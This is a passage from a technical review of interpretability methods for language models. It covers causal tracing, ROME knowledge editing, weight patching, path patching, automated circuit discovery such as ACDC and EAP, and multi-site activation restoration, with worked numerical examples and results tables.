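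The experiment covers one model and one behavior, and it used classifiers, not causal tracing, to select heads. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may affect the probabilities of given answers more than the text the model writes. But the result shows that an edit needs to be compared with equally well-optimized edits elsewhere in the model. Meng and colleagues compared edits this way by applying ROME to different layers and tokens, but only for averages over many facts.

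### What remains of the storage hypothesis

The best defense of the hypothesis relies on a 2022 conjecture by Meng and colleagues that the model could store any fact equally well in any one of its middle MLPs. ROME would then need only a layer that can perform this kind of recall, at the token where recall happens, rather than the exact layer that holds a particular fact. Edit success would not have to match tracing effects for each fact, so the relevant evidence would be the averages. In GPT-2 XL, the average trace and the edits that generalized best both point to middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of these MLPs and that ROME works better on average at this token than at others.

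This defense is consistent with a general account of recall, but not with the claim that a trace of one prompt shows which weights store that fact. It also requires the middle layers to be largely interchangeable, which is disputed. Meng and colleagues cite Sumu Zhao and colleagues' 2021 study of the language model BERT as evidence that changing the order of layers has little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite it as evidence that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model.

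Another defense of tracing is that editing and tracing address different questions, so the missing correlation between their results isn't evidence against tracing. Hase and colleagues interpret their result this way, but they point out that editing then can't be evidence for tracing either.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, question whether what ROME writes is a fact. After they used ROME to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada and Rome as the capital of Italy. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

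Niu and colleagues could edit grammar in the same way. When they edited the model to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are", the error carried over to a sentence about authors near dancers, but not to one about pilots. They conclude that MLPs store patterns of words that tend to occur together, which they don't consider knowledge.

Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing the same fact stated in reverse requires a second edit. These failures don't refute the storage hypothesis, because a one-way association can still have a location in the weights. But they do suggest that an MLP stores something less than the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. ROME may be changing something closer to a link between the words "Space Needle" and "Seattle".

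### How researchers choose layers to edit in 2026

Researchers still use causal tracing to decide where to edit a model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, applied it to 200 rules from mathematics and physics. They expressed each rule as a formula, a description in words and a worked example. One edit changed the geometric mean of a and b from √(ab) to √(a+b), so the answer for 16 and 9 became 5.

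In GPT-J, restoring MLP states had the strongest effect at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, and at layers 13 to 15 for worked examples. Three other models showed a similar separation. Their editing method, DMLE, therefore changes early layers for formulas and descriptions and middle layers for examples. The results for Qwen2-7B show how much this choice of layers contributed:

| Method | Correct use of the edited rule in examples | Consistency across all three forms |
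|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, with each form edited independently | 39.9% | 19.6% |
| All three forms, default layers | 50.6% | 82.5% |
| All three forms, layers chosen by tracing | 63.9% | 84.9% |
| DMLE, which also combines the edits for formulas and descriptions | 64.6% | 87.6% |

Most of the gain in consistency had already appeared at the default layers, before tracing was used. The traced layers helped more with worked examples, where they added 13 percentage points. But they were compared only with the default layers, which form a single block of neighboring layers. Wang and colleagues didn't test two randomly chosen groups of layers, or try editing the examples in early layers and the formulas in middle ones. So the improvement could come from editing two separate groups of layers, regardless of which layers they are.

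Park and Jo were more cautious with the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, even though their traces again pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. They cite Hase and colleagues' finding that the best place to edit may not be where tracing points, and they chose which layers to edit by trying every block of four layers on 500 facts.

In LLaDA, the average tracing effect and the success of edits had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits continued to work in later layers where the tracing effect had declined. Two other ways of locating the fact agreed closely with the trace in Dream (0.98 for both), so a faulty trace probably doesn't explain the low correlation. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages for different layers, whereas their main question was whether a fact's own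 trace predicts how well editing works for that fact.

A smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, was a clearer exception. Its trace was strongest at the first subject token, but edits succeeded 62% of the time there and 91% of the time at the last subject token.

Results from the diffusion models also show that a failed edit isn't good evidence against a location. Edits to LLaDA succeeded in 92% of cases when the new answer was one token long, but in only 27% when it was four tokens long. Park and Jo traced the failures to having optimized the edit for a completely masked answer, even though the model fills in a long answer step by step. When they included partly filled answers in the optimization, success with four tokens rose to 73%, and they were still editing the same layers.

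### Transplanting weights between two models

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that tests a module's weights more directly. The method needs two models with the same architecture, one of which has an ability that the other lacks or has only weakly. The paper's main pair was Llama-3.2-3B and its developer's instruction-tuned version.

They first needed a score for whether a model's hidden state encoded an instruction, such as one to answer in capital letters. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference between the hidden states at one position to get a direction for the instruction. They chose the layer where adding this direction to the base model most increased its compliance. The score S is the similarity between this direction and a model's hidden state at that layer.

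The test then has three steps:

1. Run both models on the same prompt and record S_base and S_tuned.
2. Copy the weights of a single attention head or MLP neuron from the tuned model into the base model. For a head, this covers only the weights that form its queries and its output.
3. Run the modified base model on the same prompt and record S_patched.

The result is the share of the gap between the models that the transplanted weights close, averaged over prompts:

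recovered fraction = (S_patched − S_base) / (S_tuned − S_base)

If S is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the transplant, the recovered fraction is 0.25.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues also patched activations, copying a component's activation from the tuned model into the base model on the same prompt. That activation includes the effects of the tuned model's earlier layers, whereas a transplanted component takes the base model's activations as input.

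In the earlier "Seattle" example, suppose that tuning trained layer 5 to write the signal but left the amplifier in layer 15 unchanged. Patching layer 15's activation recovers 3 of the 4 units. Transplanting layer 15's weights recovers nothing, because they are the same in both models. Transplanting layer 5's weights recovers all 4 units.

Sun and colleagues found a similar difference between the two rankings for the capital-letters instruction. Activation patching mostly highlighted attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, whereas weight patching highlighted neurons in early layers. Few components ranked highly in both.

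Further tests suggested that the two groups have different roles. Disabling a few of the heads found by activation patching badly damaged the tuned model's ability to follow the instruction, but transplanting their weights into the base model recovered little of it. Transplanting the early neurons found by weight patching recovered much more. Sun and colleagues propose that early neurons detect the instruction, middle-layer heads collect and pass on the result, and later neurons turn it into text.

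They also searched for neurons that supply the top 20 heads from activation patching. Across six kinds of instruction in the 3-billion-parameter model, weight patching had also found an average of 35% of these neurons, and 54% for the best-matching head. Larger models gave similar figures. This supports the proposed sequence, but the two searches aren't independent. At the level of neurons, both multiply the change in each weight during tuning by an estimate of how much that weight matters, so some overlap is likely whether or not the proposed sequence is right.

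Sun and colleagues relied on such estimates because testing every neuron exactly takes too long. For the 3-billion-parameter model, exact tests took about 25 hours and the estimate took about six seconds. The top 1,000 neurons from each method overlapped by 80%. In a 13-billion-parameter model the overlap was only 49%, so the neuron rankings for that model are less certain.

Weight patching transplants one component at a time, so it can also miss components that depend on each other. If tuning had made layer 5 write the signal and layer 15 amplify it, transplanting layer 15 alone would recover nothing, although the tuned model uses both. Sun and colleagues saw signs of such dependence among the early neurons. No single neuron accounted for the behavior, but disabling a fairly small group could make it collapse suddenly.

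The results also depend on how well a single direction represents an instruction. Sun and colleagues found directions reliable enough for this analysis for only six tasks in the benchmark they used.

Weight patching's main limitation is that it can only detect differences between the two models. A high score for an early neuron means that tuning changed how the model handles instructions there. Weights that are identical in both models may be just as necessary, but transplanting them has no effect. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding the weights that store the Space Needle's location, which a base model would normally have learned before tuning. To find them, a researcher would need a similar model that doesn't know this fact.

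## Path patching: sending the change along chosen connections

When a researcher restores the state at "le" after layer 15, every later module that reads from that position receives information from the clean vector, so the score measures their combined effect. Path patching gives the clean value only to chosen modules, while the others still receive the corrupted value. If the answer still returns, the chosen connections were enough to restore it in that context.

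The residual stream makes this easy to do. A module's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the software can change one term of that sum for one reader. Let u be a module that writes to the stream, and v a later module that reads from it. To restore only the connection from u to v, the software computes

input to v = corrupted stream + (clean output of u − corrupted output of u)

Other modules don't receive this correction, so they can change only by reading v's changed output. An ordinary restoration of u would add the same difference to the input of every later module that reads from u. Meng and colleagues' frozen-MLP test was an early measurement of this kind, but it blocked many routes at once.

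### Sender and receiver in four passes

Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to study how GPT-2 small performs the indirect object identification task. They used it to find which attention heads influence a given part of the network directly rather than through other heads.

Their procedure has one sender, an attention head, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or a query, key or value input to a later head. The query comes from the position that is collecting information, and the keys come from the positions it could collect from. The better the query matches a position's key, the more attention that position gets. The values contain the information that the head then moves.

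The procedure works in the noising direction, with three unrelated names in the corrupted sentence.

1. Run the model on the corrupted sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the clean sentence and save its activations.
3. Run the clean sentence again, but give the sender its corrupted output. Freeze all other heads at their outputs from pass 2, and recompute the MLPs and the layer norms, which are the rescaling steps. Save the inputs that the receivers would now get.
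4. Run the clean sentence once more, with the sender back at its clean value. Give the receivers the inputs saved in pass 3 and compute everything after them as usual. Record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

The freezing in pass 3 isolates the connection. Without it, a third head could read the sender's changed output and pass the change on to the receiver. Pass 4 lifts the freeze because the change at the receiver may reach the output only through later heads. If the receiver is the final residual stream, no heads come after it, and the logits are the same as in pass 3.

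The score is the change in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Swapping the roles of the two sentences in each pair would turn the procedure into a restoration.

### Giving each path its own input

The general form of path patching comes from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023). It can be applied to any set of paths from input to output, in any network that can be drawn as a graph of functions.

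A value that feeds two later computations appears only once in such a graph, so changing it affects both. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore copy the value, along with everything that leads to it, until each copy feeds only one computation. Every path then starts from its own copy of the input, and the researcher can use clean input for some copies and corrupted input for the others.

Their example is a network with two layers, f0 and f1, and connections that skip each layer:

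A = f0(x) + x

G = f1(A) + A

Both f1 and the output read A. Copying gives a function with four inputs, one for each path:

G = f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀

If all four inputs are equal, this is the original network. Suppose f0 doubles its input and f1 triples it, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. In the clean run, A is 3 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. In the corrupted run, everything is 0, so the total effect is 12.

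An ordinary restoration of f0's output sets it to 2. Then A is 2 and the output is 6 + 2 = 8, so the restoration recovers 8 of 12. Path patching splits the 8 into 6 that go through f1 and 2 that go directly to the output.

In this network, the effects of the four paths add up to the total. They no longer do if f1 squares its input instead of tripling it, although the clean output is still 9 + 3 = 12:

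| Only path with clean input | Recovered if f1(a) = 3a | Recovered if f1(a) = a² |
|---|---|---|
| x → f0 → f1 → output | 6 | 4 |
| x → f0 → output | 2 | 2 |
| x → f1 → output | 3 | 1 |
| x → output | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the four | 12 | 8 |
| All four paths clean | 12 | 12 |

The missing 4 comes from the square. When both paths into f1 are clean, f1 computes (2 + 1)² = 9, but the separate squares, 4 and 1, add up to 5. The remaining 4 appears only when both paths are clean, so it can't be attributed to either path alone. It is an interaction as defined earlier, but between two paths.

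Noising counts it twice. Corrupting only the path through f0 and f1 in the clean run lowers the output by 8, and corrupting only the path from x to f1 lowers it by 5. Adding the losses from the two direct paths brings the total to 16. Path patching locates an effect more precisely, but its scores still depend on the direction of the experiment.

Paths can also cancel each other out. If f0(x) were −x, A would always be 0, because the two paths into it would carry opposite numbers. Patching either path alone would change the output, even though together they contribute nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same replacement input for all the paths they consider unimportant, so that opposite contributions still cancel.

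### Mediation and amplification

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to distinguish two arrangements that look alike when one patches whole components. In mediation, component A affects the output only through component B. In amplification, A affects the output directly, and B also takes A's output as input and strengthens the signal.

The two-layer network in which f1 triples its input is an amplifier, since f0 contributes 2 directly and f1 adds 6. If we remove the connection that skips f1 and have f1 multiply by 4 instead, the clean output is still 12 and restoring f0 still recovers 8, but f1 now mediates the whole effect. Restoring only the direct connection from f0 to the output recovers 2 in the first network and nothing in the second, which has no such connection.

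B can also partly cancel A's effect, which would make A look less important in an ordinary restoration than it would through its direct connection alone.

Path patching also helps with the imaginary "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, where restoring the head alone had no effect. Restoring two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, brings the answer back. The head then computes its correct output by itself and passes it on.

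In the other direction, one can corrupt all but three connections and keep the answer. The third runs from the head to the neuron, and it did not need to be included in the restoration because the model recomputed it. A successful restoration of paths can therefore leave out part of the circuit.

### Tracing the indirect-object circuit backward

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked toward the input. At each step they tested every head as a sender, kept those with a large effect, and made these the receivers for the next step.

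| Receiver | Heads with a large direct effect | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | name movers |
| Logits | L10H7, L11H10 | negative name movers |
| Queries of the name movers | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | S-inhibition heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads | detect the repeated name |
| Keys of the induction heads | L2H2, L4H11 | previous-token heads |

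The table, read from bottom to top, describes an algorithm. Early heads detect that "John" has already appeared. The S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the last token, where it changes the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy her name to the output. Testing the keys of the S-inhibition heads added three more heads that help detect the repetition.

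Choosing which of the receiver's inputs to patch made this account more specific than a ranking of heads. The S-inhibition heads matter because they change the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues corrupted that connection for all four heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

They then separated what the signal contains by patching in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with altered names or positions. Let position be 1 if the information about where "John" first appears is intact and −1 if it is reversed. Let name be 1 if the information about the name itself is intact, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. The results roughly fit

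logit difference = 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. The position of the repeated name therefore matters more than the name itself.

Patching single heads reveals much less of the circuit. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", it revealed at most one of the three name movers under any combination of corruption method and metric, and none when they corrupted with noise and measured probability. A different change of names did reveal all three, but they concluded that finding the full circuit requires both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

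One likely reason for the difference is that later heads change their outputs when a name mover is patched, which can offset the change. L9H9, for example, had only a small noising effect. In path patching to the logits, the other heads are frozen, so they can't offset the change.

The same freezing hides heads that take over when others are disabled. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching in this altered model and found heads that had taken over the name movers' function. They added eight of these to the circuit as backup name movers, bringing it to 26 heads.

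When Wang and colleagues set all heads outside the circuit to average values, the model kept 87% of its original logit difference of 3.56, but this doesn't show that the circuit is complete. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets where the two differed by as much as 3.09, so something outside the circuit could still do the task.

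The account did predict a mistake that the model makes. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

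### Testing an explanation of induction heads

Path patching can also test an existing explanation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied it to induction, the tendency to continue a repeated sequence the way it continued earlier. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model that does this predicts "athan".

The standard explanation involves two heads. A previous-token head adds information at the "athan" position that the token before it was "N". When "N" appears again, an induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "athan" and copy it.

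They tested this on a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. It had one previous-token head in its first layer, L0H0, and two induction heads in its second, L1H5 and L1H6. Their first hypothesis allowed the induction heads only three kinds of information:

- for the query, the current token's own embedding
- for the value, the embedding of the token to be copied
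- for the key, the output of the previous-token head

All other paths into the induction heads received text from an unrelated document. Paths that bypassed these heads stayed clean. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then measured how much the model's loss changed on each token. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The score is

proportion explained = 1 − (average change under the hypothesis / average change when all paths through the induction heads are replaced)

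They took the absolute value of each change before averaging, so that improvements on some tokens couldn't cancel out damage on others. Wang and colleagues compared averages, which allows this cancellation.

| Hypothesis | What it adds | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | | 28.2% |
| Positional | first-layer heads as further routes for the same tokens | 48.6% |
| Long | up to three recent tokens for queries and keys | 55.2% |
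| Final | the copied token itself as information for the keys of L1H5 | 73.5% |

The first refinement came from attention patterns, which showed that several first-layer heads attend partly to the token they are on. Their output is therefore another encoding of that token, which the induction heads could also have learned to use. Adding these routes raised the score for the value input alone from 64.1% to 86.2%, and for the query input from 48.7% to 72.6%. The score for the key input hardly rose, from about 53% to 55.8%, which suggested that earlier tokens mattered there.

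Another first-layer head attends to several recent tokens. The second refinement therefore let the model match a longer sequence, such as two repeated tokens instead of one.

To find what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens where the patched model did worse than the original. Many were names that had appeared before, such as "Newport". They propose that L1H5 also does something simpler than induction, called parroting, which makes a word more likely because it has already appeared, regardless of what preceded it. To do this, the head must recognize the word itself, and adding that path gave the final 73.5%.

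A comparison of two groups of tokens supports this. Before the last refinement, the hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only 46% on uncommon words that had appeared earlier. The same table implies 44% for the full dataset, but the paper reports 55.2% elsewhere, so the figures are more useful for comparing the groups than as exact values.

The standard explanation was therefore correct about the main parts but left out much of what these two heads do. A heatmap of single restorations could not have shown this, because restoring a single state doesn't specify which inputs a head may use.

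A high score would not have proved the explanation complete either. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that decides by majority vote among identical components. A hypothesis that includes any majority of them explains 100% of the behavior, even though it omits other components that also vote.

### Searching through all the connections

There are too many paths to search exhaustively. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. This gives 26 choices per layer and about 95 quadrillion paths, even without distinguishing token positions or the three inputs of a head.

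Automated methods therefore search through edges, which are single connections between two modules. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of them if the query, key and value of each head count as separate inputs. An exact test of every edge takes one run per edge for each pair of prompts.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The algorithm starts with the whole network and works backward from the output. At each module, it replaces the value on one incoming edge at a time with its corrupted value. If this increases the difference between the output distribution and the original by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm removes the edge permanently. Otherwise, it keeps the edge.

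One test of ACDC used the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand, covering all five component types in the known circuit.

ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. When Conmy and colleagues scored the indirect object task by logit difference, ACDC missed the negative name movers, because removing a harmful component improves the score. When they used a measure of the whole output distribution, ACDC recovered them only at very low thresholds. On two small networks compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when they replaced activations with corrupted ones but found the exact circuit when they used zeros.

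The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect the circuit it finds. If either of two edges is enough, as in an OR gate, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first. It then keeps the other, which has become necessary. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of the two edges.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of corrupting each edge from the slope of the score:

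estimated change = (corrupted value − clean value) · gradient at the clean value

Two forward passes supply the values, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for all edges. The highest-ranked edges form the circuit.

The estimate assumes that the slope is constant between the clean and corrupted values. In the two-layer network with the squaring f1, the edge from f0 to f1 changes from 2 to 0, and the slope of a² at the clean value of 3 is 6. The estimated loss is 6 × 2 = 12, but the actual loss is 3² − 1² = 8.

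A later variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. In this example the average slope is 3, so the estimate is 6. The estimates for the four paths are then 6, 2, 3 and 1, which add up to the total effect of 12 because the method divides the interaction of 4 equally between the two paths into f1. This equal split is a convention and doesn't mean that either path could produce its share alone.

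In a small transformer that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates only weakly matched the exact effects of patching (R² = 0.27). EAP still recovered the circuits humans had found better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Running ACDC on the edges EAP had selected further improved the results on the documentation task.

### How the automated methods compare

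Agreement with circuits found by hand is an imperfect standard, since people also miss edges and include unnecessary ones. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior when all other edges carry corrupted values. They define

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with nothing intact) / (full model's score − score with nothing intact)

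They calculate this for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The final score is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. These are some of the results:

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
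| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution to whole modules | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark. The practical reason to work with connections is that methods that select whole modules did much worse, probably because including a module means including all its outgoing edges.

Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than its approximations in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is so slow. They also point out that it tests each edge separately, while the effect of removing many edges together may differ. The squaring network shows how this can happen, since the missing 4 does not appear in any list of exact single-path effects.

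Later papers build on these methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient step in the benchmark's best attribution methods with another attribution rule and reports good results for edges in Llama 3.1. *MechRL* (2026) trains a single pruning policy on twelve behaviors of GPT-2 small, and the policy also found a circuit for a behavior it was not trained on. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies EAP-IG to models with up to 4 billion parameters and selects the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness.

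But a model can have more than one faithful circuit for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. They varied only how often those tokens appeared in the training data, and ran the search three times for each condition.

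The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges, but this may not mean that the model handles the tokens differently. Repeated searches within the same frequency range also produced different circuits that worked equally well, and edges found for one range improved performance on the others. In all models above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

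Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges. As a check, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that did use different components, and their tests detected the difference. Their conclusion covers only connections between whole modules, so the tests could have missed differences between token positions or inside a module.

They also found that a common way of evaluating circuits can hide the problem. Some researchers keep all outgoing edges of any module with at least one selected edge, which restores connections the search had rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points above what the selected edges alone achieved. A circuit can therefore look accurate because of what the whole modules do, even if the chosen connections are not enough.

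### The graph and the prompts behind a path

Whether a connection counts as direct depends on how the researcher draws the network. Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLPs in pass 3, so a signal from a head through an MLP to the logits counted as a direct effect of the head. In ACDC's graph, the same signal crosses two edges, with the MLP as a mediator. Both descriptions are valid, but they can give different direct effects for the same head.

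Splitting a layer into heads, a sequence into token positions, or a vector into parts gives a finer graph, which can separate more effects. Barez and colleagues describe an extension of EAP called PEAP, which follows edges between token positions. Each split adds connections to test, and a path that looks simple in a coarse graph may consist of several distinct paths.

The choice of prompts matters just as much. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", with a number in place of N, and studied how the heads use that number to predict what follows. When they added noise to the number in the input to head L5H6, the probability that the model continues with a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they instead gave this head its activation from a prompt with another number, the probability was 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps recognize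 that a number is present, which remains true when one number replaces another.

A path can therefore be important for one comparison but not for another. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) partly addresses this by requiring a circuit to stay faithful over a continuous range of replacement values and formally verifying that it does. The guarantee applies only to the range the researcher specifies.

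Patching even a well-chosen path shows where a signal travels but not what the modules along it compute. Networks A and B from the earlier example do their lookup at different steps, but both send the signal along the same path from the subject to the last token. Restoring that path recovers the total effect in both networks.

Wang and colleagues needed other experiments to establish what the heads do. To check that the name movers copy names, they took the hidden state at each name after the first layer's MLP, multiplied it by the matrices that determine what a head writes, and converted the result to logits. For the three name movers, the original name was among the five most likely tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

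## Restoring several states together

Some states restore the answer only in combination, as the two connections in the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit do. Tracing states one at a time gives each of them a score near zero. Multi-site restoration can find them because it puts two or more clean activations into the same corrupted run. But a large enough set of states will always restore the answer, regardless of how the network uses them.

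### Four runs for two states

To see how states A and B combine, a researcher needs four runs on the same corrupted prompt. One restores neither state, one restores only A, one restores only B, and one restores both. Then

interaction = score with both − score with A − score with B + score with neither

The formula is the one that compared a component with its bypass, except that B takes the place of the bypass and everything else stays corrupted in all four runs. Suppose that 0 stands for the corrupted run's score and 1 for the clean run's. Two made-up pairs of states show what the result can look like:

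| States restored | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Interaction | +0.7 | −0.85 |

In the first pair, restoring A adds 0.1 while B is corrupted and 0.8 while B is clean. The states behave much like the inputs of an AND gate, and most of their joint effect can't be attributed to either one alone. These numbers don't show how the states depend on each other. A later neuron might require both, or one state might determine where an attention head attends while the other holds what the head copies.

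In the second pair, restoring either state alone is nearly enough, and restoring the other as well adds only 0.05. A and B may hold separate copies of the same information, as in an OR gate, or A may pass its information to B. Network A from the earlier example works the second way. Restoring the subject's state after the lookup, the last token's state after the copying, or both recovers 7, so the interaction is −7. The restore-then-reset test can help distinguish these explanations, because resetting B destroys A's effect only if that effect depends on B.

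A large negative interaction is also partly due to arithmetic. If scores can't exceed 1, two states that each score 0.9 alone must have an interaction of −0.8 or lower.

The measured interaction also depends on the choice of score. In the example from Khemais with two identical components, patching either one raises the decision score from −1 to 0.5, and patching both raises it to 2. The gain from patching both, 3, equals the sum of the two individual gains of 1.5, so the interaction is zero. But the network changes its answer when the decision score becomes positive. A researcher who records only whether the answer changed would get 0 with no patch and 1 with either or both components patched, which gives an interaction of −1.

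### Two examples from real models

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* needed a joint restoration to find out how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". It restored each head in layer 14 together with the layer 13 state at the second number, and compared the result to a baseline run with only that state restored. The one head that stood out copies information about the first number to the position of the second.

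The study also found that, at the second number's position, the model represents each number along its own direction in the residual stream. Patching the two directions separately in one run worked nearly as well as patching the whole plane they span, so up to this point the model just adds the two pieces of information. It compares the numbers afterwards, in MLP neurons that respond to particular combinations of them.

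The Laya traces by Khan and colleagues show the opposite pattern. These traces restored the markers and names separately, then both together with the descriptions. Restoring the descriptions alone never changed the score by more than 0.05, so they can be ignored here. The published scores give an approximate interaction between markers and names of −0.04 at layer 8, −0.29 at layer 13, −0.46 at layer 16, −0.14 at layer 20 and 0 at layer 24. The overlap is greatest around the layers where information moves from the names to the markers, so the negative values probably reflect one route restored at two points rather than two independent copies of the information.

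### Runs of ten module outputs

Meng and colleagues already restored several states together in their 2022 study. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module generally had a negligible effect, which suggested to them that the decisive information builds up over many layers. They therefore restored ten neighboring outputs at one token in the same run, from four layers before a central layer to five layers after it, and fewer near the first and last layers.

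Restoring MLP outputs had the largest average effect at the last subject token, in a run centered on layer 17 (layers 13 to 22). It raised the average probability of the right answer from 8.47% to 15.0%, compared with 27.0% on the intact prompt. Restoring attention outputs had the largest effect at the last word of the prompt, in a run centered on layer 32, and raised the average probability to 16.5%.

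The effect could be much larger for individual prompts. When Meng and colleagues chose the best run of MLP outputs for each prompt separately, the average probability was 23.6%. This recovers about four fifths of the probability lost to the noise, but choosing the best of many runs biases the average upward.

After the run of ten, the hidden state at the subject token is

h(i, 22) = corrupted h(i, 12) + the sum of clean m(i, j) + the sum of recomputed a(i, j), for layers j from 13 to 22

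The software sets each of the ten MLP outputs to its value from the clean run, so none of these outputs depends on the others in this experiment. The score therefore measures the combined effect of restoring all ten vectors and doesn't show which MLPs depend on which others.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much of the score from restoring several layers together comes from interactions between them. They restored the MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL one layer at a time, added up the effects for neighboring layers, and compared these sums with the effects of restoring the same layers jointly. With Gaussian noise and probability as the score, the joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. If both methods peak at the same place, interactions make up 29%, 43% and 37% of the joint peak, respectively.

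In the other settings, which included logit differences and swapped subjects, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher. The curvature of the probability scale is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. Several layers may together do something that none can do alone, such as greatly raising the correct answer's logit. Or restoring neighboring layers may keep corrupted information from flowing through them, which a single restoration can't do. Only the first explanation would mean that these layers cooperate in recalling the fact. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first, restoring a run of several layers only when the single effects are small, and treating the result as a property of the whole run. For ten layers, the interaction is a total over 1,013 possible combinations of two or more modules, so it can't be attributed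 to any particular combination.

### Restoring a whole layer

As a researcher restores more states together, fewer routes remain for the corruption to reach the output. Restoring every position at one layer blocks all of these routes, so the run must finish exactly as the clean run did, and recovering the clean output doesn't show which states matter.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. They ran the small language model SmolLM2-135M on "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced the entire residual stream at one layer with the one from "What is the capital of Australia?" The model answered "Canberra" whichever of its 30 layers they used, and its output distribution exactly matched the one for the Australian question. The same held for all 24 layers of a second model.

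Qasim and colleagues used this result to save memory. Language models normally store intermediate vectors, called keys and values, for every earlier token and layer so that they don't have to compute them again. Because the residual stream determines these vectors, a program can safely delete them and recompute them later. In one 4-billion-parameter model, this reduced the storage for each token from 136 to 5 kilobytes. The same dependence on the residual stream makes whole-layer restoration useless for finding where a computation happens.

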